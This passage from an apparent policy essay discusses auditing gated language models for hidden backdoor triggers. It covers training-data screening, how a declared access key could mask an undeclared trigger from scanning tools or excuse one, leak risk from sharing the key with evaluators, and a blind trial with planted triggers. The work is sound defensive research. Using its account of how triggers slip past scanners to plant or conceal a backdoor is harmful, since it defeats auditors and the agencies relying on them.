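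Checking the training data was the most effective method Lamerton and Roger tried. They had a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, rate how concerning 100 random training conversations were. When one conversation in eight promoted the loyalty, five of the seven conversations with the worst rating were ones that promoted it. When the share was one in 32, one of the three with the worst rating did. Reading just those three would have given an examiner good reason to investigate.

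However, the offending conversations openly encouraged extreme acts. Examples that taught a model to slightly underestimate one foreign army would look like ordinary analysis. Banerjee and Aarne also warn that some poisoned datasets get past filters even when the defender knows exactly what the attack targets.

### How a declared key can hide another trigger

A declared key makes an audit harder for military and intelligence buyers to interpret. If a model is supposed to have no triggers, finding one is a reason to reject the model or investigate further. An auditor of a gated model expects to find a trigger, and may stop looking after finding one.

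An auditor's scanning tools may also find the declared key and miss a hidden trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner sorts the training fragments it extracts into groups and searches only the largest group for triggers. A key repeated as often as SudoLM's could easily dominate that group, and a trigger trained on a few hundred examples might never enter the search. Khilar's method returns only its top candidate, which could be a piece of the declared key. There appears to be no published test of either tool on a model with both a declared key and a hidden trigger, so it is unknown how much the key would mask the trigger.

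A declared key can also give the developer an excuse. If an auditor finds an odd string that makes the model less cautious, the developer can say it is a near-copy of the key, and that may well be true. Even a string that looks nothing like the key may have an innocent explanation, because Reese and colleagues found that models can develop trigger-like weaknesses from accidental patterns in their training data. An undeclared trigger is therefore a reason to investigate the developer, but it doesn't prove sabotage.

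### Giving the key to a cleared evaluator

The developer can reduce these problems by giving a cleared evaluator the key and all the data used to train it. The evaluator could then fill in the whole matrix, remove the key from the scanner's list of candidates, and search the remaining groups. She could also read the training data for other recurring strings and for privileged answers that are subtly wrong.

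The auditor could also use the declared data to build a better comparison. Khilar's method and activation-matched fine-tuning both compare the suspect model with reference models that should be clean. She could instead train her own copies of the base model on the declared data, and these would contain the declared permission and, if the data were clean, no other trigger. The key would then look normal in the comparison, and an undeclared trigger should stand out more. This is only a proposal, but the tools for trying it already exist.

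Disclosure works only if the developer hands over everything, and a dishonest one could leave out the incriminating examples. Repeating the training would help expose the omission, but Banerjee and Aarne point out that training runs are hard to reproduce exactly. They recommend cryptographically signed records of each saved version of a model, with its data sources and test results. A buyer would need to require these records before training starts.

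The base model may also contain a backdoor unrelated to the key. Banerjee and Aarne cite evidence that 250 malicious documents are enough to plant one in models with up to 13 billion weights, and no evaluator can read an entire pretraining dataset. Disclosure would still at least let an evaluator do more than query the model. Banerjee and Aarne consider tests limited to queries insufficient for national security needs.

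The obvious objection is that every evaluator who learns the key is another person who can leak it. If each of $n$ people independently has a probability $p$ of leaking the key in a year, the chance of at least one leak is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n.$$

If 20 people already know the key and each has a 0.5% chance of leaking it, the total risk of a leak is 9.5%. Sharing the key with two evaluators would raise that to 10.4%. The increase is small because so many people already know the key. If only two people knew it, adding two evaluators would double the risk from about 1% to 2%.

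Replacing the key after the audit wouldn't solve this, because it would require more training and leave the agency with a model that nobody had audited. The evaluator would have to repeat at least part of her work on the new model, and would need the new key to do it.

It is better to make a leak less harmful by having the serving system add the key only after a login and strip it from anything users type. Outsiders could then do little on the live system with a string that an evaluator leaked. The evaluator could also do much of her testing through software that inserts the key without showing it to her, but she would still need the string, or software that recognizes it, to filter the scanner's results. A protected tag avoids the problem of leaks because its wording isn't secret.

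Secrecy has its own risk, because the few people who handle the key and its data are also the best placed to plant an undeclared trigger. Banerjee and Aarne make a similar point about the filters that developers use to catch poisoned data. They say that dividing up knowledge of the filters limits what an insider can learn but also concentrates power in the few people who understand the whole system. For an agency, an outside check on the people who handle the key is probably worth a slightly higher chance of a leak.

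A separate permissive model needs no such disclosure. The evaluator can test its permissive behavior directly, and any trigger she finds is unexpected. The model could still contain a hidden backdoor, but there would be no declared key that could mask the backdoor or be used to excuse it.

### A blind trial with planted triggers

An independent team could measure how well evaluators detect undeclared triggers by planting them in some of a group of gated models. The triggers should include random strings, descriptions of the user, and cues that work only together with the declared key. The team should also plant the same kinds of triggers in models with no gate, to measure how much a declared key masks them. At least some of the models should be as large as those that agencies use.

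Separate groups of evaluators would then audit the models without knowing which had been altered. One group would get only the models, another would also get the key, and a third would get the key and the training data as well. If a group found the hidden trigger in all of 59 altered models, the team could say with 95% confidence that the group misses fewer than one in 20. To measure false alarms, the team would need a similar number of gated models with no hidden trigger.

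If the evaluators with the key and data found nearly every trigger and rarely accused an honest developer, agencies could reasonably accept gated models on condition of full disclosure. If they did well on the models without a gate but missed the same triggers behind a declared key, the key would be masking the triggers, and agencies should prefer a separate permissive model. If they also missed many triggers in the models without a gate, moving the permission to a separate model wouldn't be enough, and agencies would have to rely on controlling who trains their models and monitoring what the models do.
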